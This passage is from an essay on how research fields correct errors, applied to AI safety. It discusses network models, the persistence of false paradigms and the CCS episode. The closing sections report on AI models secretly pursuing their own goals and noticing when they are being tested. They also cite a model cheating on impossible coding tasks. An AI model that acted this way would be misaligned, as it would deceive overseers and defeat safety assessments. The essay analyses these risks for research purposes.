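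Zollman uses stomach ulcer research as a historical example. In 1954 a doctor named Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, but the stain Palmer used shows the responsible bacterium poorly. In Zollman's account, the study convinced most researchers to give up on bacteria for decades, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that they cause most ulcers. Some later historical work suggests that researchers had lost interest in the idea before Palmer's study, so the study may deserve less of the blame. Even so, a negative result in AI safety could mislead researchers in the same way, since it may come from a bug or a poor choice of layer. The early dismissal of the ideas behind adversarial training was a similar mistake.

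The benefit of seeing less of other people's work is much less general than Zollman thought. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) re-ran the models with a wider range of settings. With ten scientists, the ring's advantage over the fully connected group was under 2 percentage points when the methods' success rates differed by 1 point, and it vanished when they differed by 2.5 points. With 100 scientists and nearly equal methods, the ring found the better method every time and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time, but the ring needed an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group.

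Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that the effect matters only when learning is hard because there are few researchers, little data or very similar methods. Even then, rather than hiding results, they prefer remedies such as having some people keep exploring the less popular method or requiring more data before anyone gives it up. Temporary disagreement was still valuable in all the models they discuss. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many other ways of improving group decisions work by prolonging such disagreement.

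AI safety probably meets some of these conditions, since it has few researchers and many of its results come from a handful of models and datasets. It may therefore be worthwhile for a few groups to continue with an approach after its first failure, even if most of them fail too. This doesn't justify having dozens of people extend the same unchecked result, because that reduces the variety of approaches in the field.

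### When false ideas persist

Follow-up can also fail because the field never accepts the correction. *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) models a field split between two schools of thought, one of which describes the world better. Senior scientists train students, who adopt their teacher's school and never switch. A randomly chosen senior scientist decides whether each student gets a permanent post. The better school tends to produce better research, but evaluators are somewhat biased towards their own school.

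Without this bias, an evaluator would reject a candidate from the better school with probability α and one from the worse school with a higher probability, which Akerlof and Michaillat call the field's power. They write power as 1 − β, so β is the chance that a candidate from the worse school gets a post. The strength of the bias is ε. They prove that the better school always wins in the end if

power ≥ α + ε/(1 + ε)

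If power is lower, the better school wins only if its share of senior scientists starts above

σ* = ½ [1 − (1 − α − β) / ((α + β)ε)]

Suppose α is 0.4, power is 0.5 and ε is 0.2. The field would need a power of about 0.57 to be safe, and σ* is 22%. If the better school starts with 10% of the senior scientists, 54% of its candidates get posts, compared with 58% from the worse school. The better school therefore shrinks until it disappears. If power rises to 0.6, the better school wins from any starting point. Without bias, low power only slows the field down.

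In the model, a test that separates good ideas from bad ones can therefore change which school wins, as well as save time. This is a reason to give a high v to follow-up that produces such tests, like the random probes and planted distractors from the CCS debate. But a test helps only if the people who make appointments care about its results. In 1961 the surgeon George Crile published evidence that removing the whole breast and the muscles beneath it saved no more cancer patients than much smaller operations. Surgeons still used the larger operation in 86% of surgical cases in 1968, and a large randomised trial confirmed Crile's findings only in 1981. Akerlof and Michaillat argue that this happened because surgeons advanced by performing the standard operation well, so evidence against it had little effect on their careers.

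*Sociology of science* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, adds that people often work hard to protect weak claims, for example by promoting them in the media and suppressing dissent. The author thinks it is naive to expect a failed replication to settle the matter.

Akerlof and Michaillat's model doesn't fit CCS very well. It describes whole schools of thought, whereas CCS was one method, and Burns accepted several of the criticisms within months. Nobody's career seems to have depended on defending CCS. The model is more relevant to broad research programmes, where the people who review papers and award grants may have spent years on the approach they are judging.

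Stubbornness helps in Zollman's model, where stubborn scientists still learn from every result they see, however slowly, and don't stop anyone else from trying the other method. It does harm in Akerlof and Michaillat's, where they never change their minds and they decide who stays in the field. A research community can therefore tolerate people who persist with an unpopular method, provided they don't also control the jobs and grants of those who doubt it.

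### When correction comes too late

So far, the only cost of a fragile finding has been researchers' time. That is no longer true once somebody relies on the finding to decide whether an AI system is safe. The net value then needs another term:

net value = Σ v(1 − q) − cost − rL

Let r be the chance that someone relies on the claim before others correct it, and L the loss if that happens. In the invented example, follow-up that took 5 months had a net value of 2.4 person-months. If L is equivalent to 1,000 person-months, an r of 0.24% cancels this gain. For a catastrophe, L is so large that no number of baselines and test sets could make up for even a tiny r. An error can therefore be productive only if people correct it before anyone relies on it for something important.

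This condition may become harder to meet as AI takes over more safety research. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to study the next. The research feeds into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the new system is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the research, the assessment could be badly wrong, because much of the work calls for judgements that people can't reliably check, such as how much a test on a weaker model reveals about a stronger one.

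In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. For a powerful AI system, the experiment that exposes an overoptimistic safety assessment may be the system's release. People usually defend productive errors by saying that others will eventually find out why the claim failed, but that doesn't help if they find out because the release caused a disaster.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to spot than human ones. Training agents to produce work that people approve of removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it was being tested for scheming. If agents invent their own measures of safety, a flaw in one measure will affect all the later research that tries to improve on it. Extensions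 of a fragile finding have a similar problem, but agents could produce them far faster than people can check them.

Running many studies gives little protection if they share a weakness. Suppose a dangerous system has a 50% chance of passing each of ten tests. If the tests are independent, it has about a 0.1% chance of passing them all. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, one that would let a dangerous system pass every test, its chance of passing them all rises to about 10%, even though each test alone is only slightly easier to pass. Agents that share the same training are likely to share assumptions, and so are an AI author and an AI checker built on the same model, so a large number of AI checks is less reassuring than it seems.

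This argument is mostly theoretical. Bowkis and colleagues cite real errors by models from the first half of 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.7's attempts to cheat in 45% of trials on impossible coding tasks, but they accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith is more hopeful about experimental work because he thinks much of it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating.

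The CCS episode partly supports each view. Outsiders found the method's flaws with ordinary experiments, as Carlsmith would expect, but only because they had the correct answers to the test questions. If a company had decided whether to trust a model by using CCS on questions nobody can answer, the same flaws might have gone unnoticed.

Researchers could measure part of this risk before anyone has to rely on such work. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. The share of errors the second team misses would give a first estimate of how often reviewers miss a flaw. The estimate might be too low, because planted errors are ones that a person or an AI could recognise as errors.
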